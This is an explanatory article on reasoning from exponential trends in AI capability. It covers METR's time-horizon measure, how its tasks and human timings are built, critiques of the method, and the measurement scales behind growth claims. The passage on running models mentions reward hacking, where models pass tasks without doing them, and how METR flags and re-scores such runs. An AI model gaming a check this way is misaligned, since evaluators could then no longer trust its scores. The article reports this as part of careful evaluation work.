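# Reasoning from exponential trends in AI capabilities

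## What an exponential trend claim says

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal interval of time. Money at compound interest grows this way, and the capacity of computers did for about fifty years. Many people now say that AI capabilities are growing exponentially, usually to argue that AI will reach some momentous level, such as doing a month of a programmer's work unaided, by a certain date. Others dispute the growth or the date. Much of the disagreement is about details that the word "exponential" doesn't specify.

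The most cited trend of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the most capable models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

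METR's chart of that result, which plots time horizon against release date, soon reached people far outside the field. In spring 2025, Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that it was all over social media and had reached the Financial Times. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique from January 2026, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, recommends it to any policymaker with time for only one indicator. In April 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express described investors poring over the chart and said it might be only a slight exaggeration to say that it was holding up the world's stock markets. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the reporter that METR had not expected the line to be so straight.

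Misreadings spread with it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people took the study as confirmation that AGI, an AI able to replace most workers, would arrive within five years. The study covered software tasks and gave no date for AGI. The growth rate is also misreported. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The same day, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave the original plot's doubling time as four months. The original paper's figure was seven months, and four fits only the more recent models.

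### Growth by a constant factor

Let Y₀ be the value of the quantity today, D its doubling time, and t the time from today. Exponential growth then means

y(t) = Y₀ · 2^(t/D)

After one doubling time D, the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; after two, it has quadrupled. Over any interval of length s, the quantity grows by the factor 2^(s/D) regardless of when the interval starts, as the definition requires.

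The doubling time D of an exponential trend can be short or long. A quantity that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in a year and about a billionfold in ten years, while one that doubles every 40 years grows by 1.7% in a year and 19% in ten. Both are exponential in the same sense, and a graph of the slow one over 1,200 years has the same shape as a graph of the fast one over ten. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten starts with a bank account at 1% interest, which doubles in about 70 years. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23. Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computing capacity, has a doubling time of 18 months. Felten finds that rate remarkable, but exponential growth itself is common in nature and society.

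Some writers give a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. A quantity that grows g-fold in a year doubles every 12/log₂ g months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* translates METR's older estimate as growth of 3.3 times a year, which is equivalent to the seven-month doubling time. Its figure for recent models, tenfold a year, is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

### Straight lines, and why there is no knee

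Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

log₂ y(t) = log₂ Y₀ + t/D

This is a straight line with slope 1/D. Plotting the quantity on a logarithmic axis also gives a straight line, because equal distances along the axis stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two minutes takes as much room as the step from one hour to two hours. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, while a higher line with the same slope means a larger quantity growing at the same rate.

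Data like METR's are hard to read without a logarithmic axis. The series in the 2025 paper runs from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), with a horizon of 2 seconds, to its o3 (April 2025), with a horizon of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit less than a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, the same range is nearly twelve doublings, each the same height.

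The time axis has to be linear, though, as an exchange from 2006 shows. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had plotted the major events of biological and technological history with both axes logarithmic. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, reproduced a version in which the writer Kevin Drum had extended the straight line to the present. The extended line placed the "singularity", a moment of runaway change, at the present, and Kelly pointed out that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 with the same result. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the extension was invalid, because a straight line can be extended only when the quantity is on a logarithmic scale and time is on a linear one. When the horizontal axis is the logarithm of time before the present, each equal step to the right divides the remaining time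 by the same factor, so the line approaches the present regardless of when the graph is drawn.

Kelly's other point survives the correction. On a linear vertical axis an exponential looks flat for a long stretch and then appears to turn sharply upwards. People call the bend the knee, and they tend to find it close to the present. But the bend comes from the drawing. Stretch the vertical axis by a factor c, and

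c · Y₀ · 2^(t/D) = Y₀ · 2^((t + D·log₂ c)/D)

The right-hand side is the original curve moved D·log₂ c earlier. Stretching an exponential vertically therefore has the same effect as shifting it in time. A thousandfold zoom moves the apparent bend by about ten doubling times, so whoever draws the chart can put the bend anywhere by choosing the scale. The web page *why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* illustrates this with a single series that grows by a constant factor of 1.5. Plotted from 1900 to 1920, the series looks flat until 1910 and steep after 1915. Plotted from 1920 to 1940, it looks flat until 1930 and steep after 1935.

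A plotted exponential bends most sharply where its slope is about 0.7 vertical units per horizontal unit, but the location of that point depends on the choice of units, which is arbitrary. Measuring the time horizon in minutes instead of hours moves that point 5.9 doublings earlier, or nearly three and a half years at METR's seven-month doubling time.

So nobody can tell from an exponential's shape how far along it they are. You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Exponential Knee* is therefore mistaken to date the knee for language-based AI to December 2025. A more sensible claim is that the technology had by then passed a level at which it began to matter in practice. Kurzweil defends a claim of that sort. He grants that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but recalls the early internet. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared.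 The three doublings from 10 million to 80 million changed far more, though the curve was identical. That seems right, but the argument now depends on a particular level and a reason why that level matters, neither of which can be read off the curve.

### The crossing date and what goes into it

Call the level that matters the threshold, Y∗. The trend reaches it at the time t∗ when Y₀ · 2^(t∗/D) = Y∗. Dividing by Y₀, taking logarithms and multiplying by D gives

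t∗ = D · log₂(Y∗/Y₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining, and D is the time each one takes. Anyone who gives a date has therefore committed to five things, and to a sixth, that D will stay constant, which is easy to miss because the formula assumes it. The 2025 METR forecast includes all six.

| What the forecaster must state | Kwa and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The quantity | Time horizon at 50% success, on software and research tasks |
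| The time axis | Date on which the developer announced the model |
| The present value, Y₀ | 110 minutes (o3, April 2025) |
| The doubling time, D | 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240) |
| The threshold, Y∗ | 167 hours, about one month of human work |
| That D will persist | Assumed, with a list of forces that could change it |

Going from 110 minutes to the threshold of 167 hours is a 91-fold increase, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that would take 3.7 years, until about the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues extend the fitted line instead of starting from o3, which lies above it, so their central estimate is somewhat later, in mid-2029.

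"AI is growing exponentially" can't be checked because it doesn't name the quantity that is growing. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so the same progress can be exponential on one measure and linear on another. The claim also needs to name the time axis, because growth per year and growth per unit of computing power are different rates. The threshold needs to be specific too. METR's forecast is about month-long software tasks, and METR notes in a footnote that this is not the same as an AI that outperforms people at month-long work in general. Readers who took the forecast as a date for AGI had replaced its threshold with a Y∗ of their own.

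Persistence, the assumption that the trend will continue, is the part of the claim people most often leave unargued. The predicted date moves later, perhaps never arriving, if growth levels off, and earlier if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Even Kurzweil, who is optimistic about exponentials, says his rule for extending trends holds only if the technologies that carry them are available and do not saturate. Kwa and colleagues think that training models to act as agents and automating AI research are more likely to speed up their trend than slow it, and that limits on the growth of computing power could slow it.

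### Which errors move the date

If the true present value is k times smaller than the measured one, or the threshold is k times higher, the trend needs log₂ k more doublings to reach the threshold. This delays the date by D·log₂ k, where D is the doubling time. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at METR's rate, however distant the threshold is.

This is why Kwa and colleagues can allow that their absolute measurements might be wrong by a factor of ten and still expect AI agents, in under a decade, to do much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. If o3's true horizon in April 2025 was 11 minutes, the forecast date for a one-month horizon moves from the end of 2028 to late 2030. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds only 13 to 17 months, because horizons at 80% are four to six times shorter but double at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Fox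 tells policymakers not to worry whether the best model's horizon is 12 hours or 16, a difference of three months at seven months per doubling.

An error in D, by contrast, produces a proportional error in t∗, so a doubling time 20% too short makes the forecast wait 20% too short. Over the 6.5 doublings of the METR example, the confidence interval of 166 to 240 days gives a wait of 3.0 to 4.3 years, and a doubling time of four months would give 2.2 years. The difference grows with the number of doublings, so for a threshold 20 doublings away, a doubling time of seven months instead of four puts the date five years later.

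How much more D matters than the other inputs depends on that distance. Getting D wrong by a factor of two matters more than a tenfold error in the present value only if more than 3.3 doublings remain. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) responded to alarm over METR's result for Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 16 hours. METR's one-month threshold, 167 hours, is 3.4 doublings above that, so for this threshold the present value now matters about as much as D.

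A tenfold error is also tolerable only if it is the same for every model. Such an error shifts the line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any single model's value because an easy or hard sample of tasks raises or lowers all the models' values together. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the long-run doubling time was 196 days with both the old and the new estimates, although the three oldest models kept their old values. An error that grows over time changes the slope and so makes the estimate of D wrong.

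*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own internal work, and 41 times what Google observes. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind the chart, which is about three years if each doubling takes seven months, or under two years if each takes four. But Naam also reports that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. If it keeps widening, the doubling time for real work is longer than the chart's, which is a much more damaging objection than a constant gap. However, four months is a short period from which to judge a growth rate.

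A forecast based on an old D can quickly prove wrong. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, started from a best measured horizon of about five hours and the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised the median guess to 24 hours, with 15 as the 20th percentile. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At the old rate, going from 5 hours to 12 would take almost nine months, but Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. Some of that jump may be noise, since METR's interval for the model ran from about 5 hours to 66, and Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes a METR researcher saying that "extremely noisy" was meant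 literally. By May, however, the 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos had already passed Cotra's 20th percentile for December.

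## How capability is measured in human task time

METR can plot GPT-2's 2 seconds and Claude Mythos's 16 hours on the same chart because it measures both models against people. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and fits a curve to the model's results. Each point on the chart is the result for one model, and most objections to the chart are objections to one of these steps.

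### The tasks

Second Thoughts points out that no existing benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 to answer and questions hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all, into a suite called TH1, which it published in March 2025.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software atomic actions (SWAA) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps, such as picking the shell script out of four file names |
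| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

HCAST covers most of the range of task lengths. One of its one-minute tasks is to look up a fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models don't train on them.

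Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of METR's paper, explain that they added the atomic actions to extend the trend into the past, because models from before 2023 score zero on everything else. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's agent software, so METR entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench, and its 2-second horizon comes entirely from its results on the atomic actions.

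Many tasks are variants of one another, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one. METR groups these into families and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so that large families don't dominate the result.

### Timing the humans

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the longer tasks. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR employees did the atomic actions on a web page that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. The more than 800 timed attempts took 2,529 hours in total.

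A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. The geometric mean of n values is the nth root of their product. If three people take 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary mean is 70 minutes. The geometric mean suits a logarithmic axis because it averages the logarithms of the times. One very slow person also shifts it less than they would shift the ordinary mean.

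METR needed a different rule for RE-Bench because participants had been told to get the best score they could. It fixed the length of these tasks at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. METR had no usable human timing for 21 HCAST tasks, so its staff estimated their length from informal test runs and similar tasks.

### Running the model

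A language model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and feeds the results back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, describes the current routine. Staff first test scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks and fix whatever makes the model fail for irrelevant reasons. They then run the model six independent times on every task in the main suite (the 2025 paper used eight), for roughly a thousand runs in total.

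An automatic function scores each run as a success or failure. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. Sometimes a model gets a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several human reviewers then decide which runs to re-score. METR also checks that the model had a large enough token budget. All this usually takes at least one or two weeks per model.

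### From successes to a time horizon

METR now has a length t for each task and a record of the model's successes and failures. It fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other unknown, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

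Suppose an invented model attempts six tasks, six times each, with these results.

| Human time | Successes out of 6 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 100% | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 83% | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 67% | 66% |
| 64 minutes | 2 | 33% | 34% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 1 | 17% | 11% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 0% | 3% |

A computer tries values of h and β and keeps the pair that makes these results most probable, which here is h = 32 minutes and β = 0.685. The total number of successes provides an easy check on the horizon, because the best curve has to predict the actual total, 18 out of 36. The curve predicts 18 with h at 32 minutes, but would predict 21 with h at 64 minutes and the same β. The slope depends on how quickly successes become rarer as tasks get longer. If β were 0.3, the model would have only an 82% chance on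 the one-minute task, which it always solved, and an 18% chance on the 17-hour task, which it never solved.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so β · log₂(h/t) has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.685 gives 2.02 doublings, and a task two doublings shorter than 32 minutes takes just under 8 minutes. In general,

h₈₀ = h · 2^(−1.39/β)

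The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope (β) of roughly 0.6 on the original suite, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% one. That agrees with the four- to sixfold gap in the earlier 2025 paper.

Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%. If the formula's curve held as far as 99%, then with β at 0.6 the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% one, so a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish such figures because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do, but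 it hasn't measured this.

A model's 50% success rate on tasks as long as its horizon is an average across tasks, including some it solves reliably and some it never solves. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. When a model attempted a task several times, all the attempts came out the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from a curve of this kind. Repeating tasks therefore adds little to the precision of a horizon, which depends mainly on the number of different tasks.

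### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, so a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can work unattended for 16 hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages.

A model cannot lengthen its time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Searching ten million words for a few facts also counts as many short tasks, because people could divide up the text. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

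METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor, with little or no knowledge of the project, could do in two hours. An experienced employee can be much faster. When METR had people fix issues in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI agents did about as well as would be predicted from the contractors' times. Measured by the maintainers' times, a two-hour horizon would be somewhere between 7 and 24 minutes. This range is rough because the experiment covered only five issues.

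According to METR, an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a person's job, or half of all jobs, though people may read it that way because eight hours is a working day. METR bases its task times on people with little prior context, its tasks are nearly all about software, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. It expects horizons on all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Marcus similarly argues that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks is no evidence that a model can watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly.

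### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote an early critique with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They admired the tasks. One requires code that matches incoming payments across time zones and currencies, has a 3,000-word specification, and took human experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. But Marcus and Davis rejected the use of human completion time as the measure of difficulty, calling it a flawed premise.

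The METR tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder for AI models. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. But a task that is quick for a person can still be hard for a machine. A person can circle the r's in "strawberry" in seconds, and Marcus and Davis used that as an example of something AI could not be trusted to do.

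Human time predicts AI success less well outside METR's suite. When METR extended the method to other kinds of work, it left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the models, because success then hardly depended on human time. Nguyen and Fithian note that the link was weak for video understanding, and they cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So Marcus and Davis seem to me wrong about METR's suite but right to doubt human time as a general measure. Even within the suite, Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, which affects what a doubling of the horizon means.

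### The people METR timed

Witkin also criticizes the human times, arguing that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is small, typically about four attempts per task, and most of the people METR hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR describes them as skilled professionals, the standard it wants to compare AI with, and concedes that they probably took longer than an expert who already knows the project would.

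Averaging only the successful attempts, as METR does, creates a bias in the opposite direction. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. If the people who failed would have needed longer, METR's figures understate both the task lengths and the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the failures included and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but none of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

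Witkin's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the hours on the chart but a weaker reason to distrust the slope. The slope would be more doubtful if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

### The shortage of long tasks

TH1 had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and few just below that length. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of the time, so few that one or two more successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. For example, if the invented model had solved the 256-minute task three times instead of once, its 50% horizon would have risen from 32 minutes to 53, while its 80% horizon would have stayed at about 8 minutes.

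In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. That brought the total to 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

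However, METR had human timings for only 5 of those 31 long tasks. It estimated the lengths of the other 26, and the newest models' horizons depend on these long tasks. METR published this count and said it was working on more long tasks. An error shared by all the estimates would bend the upper end of the trend, because older models' horizons depend on shorter tasks that people actually did.

The change of suite also showed how much the choice of tasks affects the estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it has no rigid rule for selecting them. By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what TH1.1 could measure too, and METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

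### Clean tasks and automatic scoring

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and are scored by a computer. Lee contrasts this with ordinary workplaces, where goals change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Naam argues that automatic scoring selects for clearly defined work, because nobody can write a scoring program for other work. Witkin quotes METR's own acknowledgment that, among other differences from real work, the tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources.

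To see how much this matters, METR checked its longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But models improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

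That is some evidence that messiness lowers the trend line without making it less steep, though the messier half of the tasks wasn't very messy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program marks it.

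TH2, which METR published in November 2026, addresses both the shortage of long tasks and their cleanness. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR also gave models work that calls for judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. Human scoring lets METR test work that no program can score, but it is slower and brings in the scorers' opinions. The human times for the longest new tasks are also estimates, so the objection to TH1.1's long tasks applies to TH2 as well.

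## Whether the units on the vertical axis can bear growth claims

Suppose METR's estimates were exact, and a new model had a time horizon of four hours where the last one had two. The time horizon would have doubled, but that wouldn't by itself mean the new model was twice as capable. That depends on how time horizon relates to capability, and people who speak of exponential progress in AI usually mean growth in capability.

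### Order, intervals and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race show who beat whom, but first and second may be a hundredth of a second apart and second and third a minute apart. An interval scale has equal steps, so warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as warming from 20°C to 30°C, and converting to Fahrenheit doesn't change that. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length or money, has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

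| Scale | Everyday example | Claim about AI that needs at least this scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | The new model is better than the old one |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Progress was faster this year than last |
| Ratio | Length | Capability has doubled, or grows exponentially |

If a room warms from 1°C to 2°C, 4°C and 8°C in successive hours, its Celsius readings grow exponentially, doubling each hour. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, which grow by 5%, 10% and 18%. The hourly gains double on both scales, so an interval scale can show that the warming is speeding up, but not that the temperature is doubling. An ordinal scale can't show even the speeding up, because any rescaling that preserves the order is equally valid, including a logarithm, which turns an exponential into a straight line.

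Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure puts AI capability even on an interval scale. Lewis distinguishes two steps, one from a measurement to the thing measured and another from that thing to what people care about. Both steps are sound for sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Running faster also helps a footballer, but running 10% faster doesn't make them 10% better at football. A measure that correlates with ability is enough to conclude that one player is probably better than another, but saying how much better requires both steps to be nearly exact.

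### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark score of 40% means twice as many correct answers as 20%, but a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%. Scores also can't exceed 100%, and mistakes in the answer key often keep them below that. Scores that flatten near the top are therefore not evidence that AI progress is slowing.

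Between the floor and the ceiling, the size of a score gain depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement in ability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive over a narrow range of ability, while one with a wide spread of difficulty covers more of the range but is noisy because it has few questions at each level.

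Equal gains in score also don't have equal value. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 98% of the time is useless, and nearly all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. But for scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to succeeding 1% of the time might matter more than all later improvement.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have no ceiling. Some AI leaderboards compute them from users' votes between two models' answers. If the ratings of A and B are R_A and R_B, then

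P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, whether the two players are beginners or masters. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so a rating of 2,800 isn't twice as good as 1,400. But 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, is on a ratio scale. It is known as Bradley–Terry strength. Doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent, and this takes about 120 Elo points. A model that gains 120 points every year is therefore improving linearly in rating and exponentially in strength.

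The doubling is real, but it is a doubling of the odds of winning. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire the better one, while an employer who notices only differences of 50% will choose almost at random. The rating gap is large in the first case and small in the second, though the difference in productivity is the same. The problem is smaller in chess, where being good nearly means winning. But even there, today's best programs would never lose to a human in any number of games, and few people would call them infinitely better.

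### Prediction loss

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Their loss measures how badly they predict. It is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 16 has a loss of 4 bits, and one that always gives it 1 in 4 has a loss of 2 bits.

Loss has a true zero, at perfect prediction, but a model with half the loss of another, and probabilities four times as high, can be called either twice as good or four times as good. Neither number measures how much better it is at anything a user wants. Lewis compares loss to hard numbers in human testing, such as vocabulary size, where going from 2,000 words to 3,000 is a much bigger advance in a language than going from 30,000 to 31,000.

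### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that no single test's floor or ceiling limits it. The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't have to take every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks that different models have taken.

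Each test has its own slope because the same improvement can raise scores by different amounts on different tests. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index has no true zero. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an easy benchmark, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now fixes these two models at 130 and 150. GPT-5's number is 46% higher than Claude's on the old scale and 15% higher on the new one, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

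Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should "in theory" be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things people care about may not be linear in the index. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's finding, which draws on ECI slopes, that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. If a point near the top of the scale represented a smaller advance than a point lower down, part of the measured speed-up would come from the scale.

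According to Lewis, the equal steps come from the choice of the curve σ. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, σ makes a rise from 50% to 73% the same size as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different curve would space these scores differently, and it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. When Ho and colleagues replaced σ with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good. Lewis thinks this choice matters little to the broad trend. The more doubtful assumption is that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If hard benchmarks follow a differently shaped curve from easy ones, the upper part of the scale could be stretched or squeezed by an unknown amount.

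In Ho and colleagues' analysis, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which looks odd because many people were less impressed by the later jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released in between made it feel smaller, or that the data on old models are too sparse. Lewis sees the result as a sign that the intervals are products of the model's assumptions.

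A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The problem gets worse when people are placed on the same scale, because some benchmarks that are trivial for humans are hard for AI models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* addresses this by assigning each test-taker four ability scores instead of one.

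### Two charts of the same progress

Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Minutes have a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one. But the task lengths are rough estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which probably inflates the best models' horizons, perhaps by a lot.

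Time horizons can even rank models in the wrong order. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, a strictly better result than its real one. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

Lewis's main argument, however, would apply even if time horizons were perfectly accurate. Lewis begins with two charts that seem to disagree, and contends that they are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes. In one, the best ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, which looks like steady progress. In the other, the time horizon shoots upwards on a linear axis.

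Ho and colleagues had already found a conversion between them. They fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of time horizon for about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the others. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation, and the fitted formula was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

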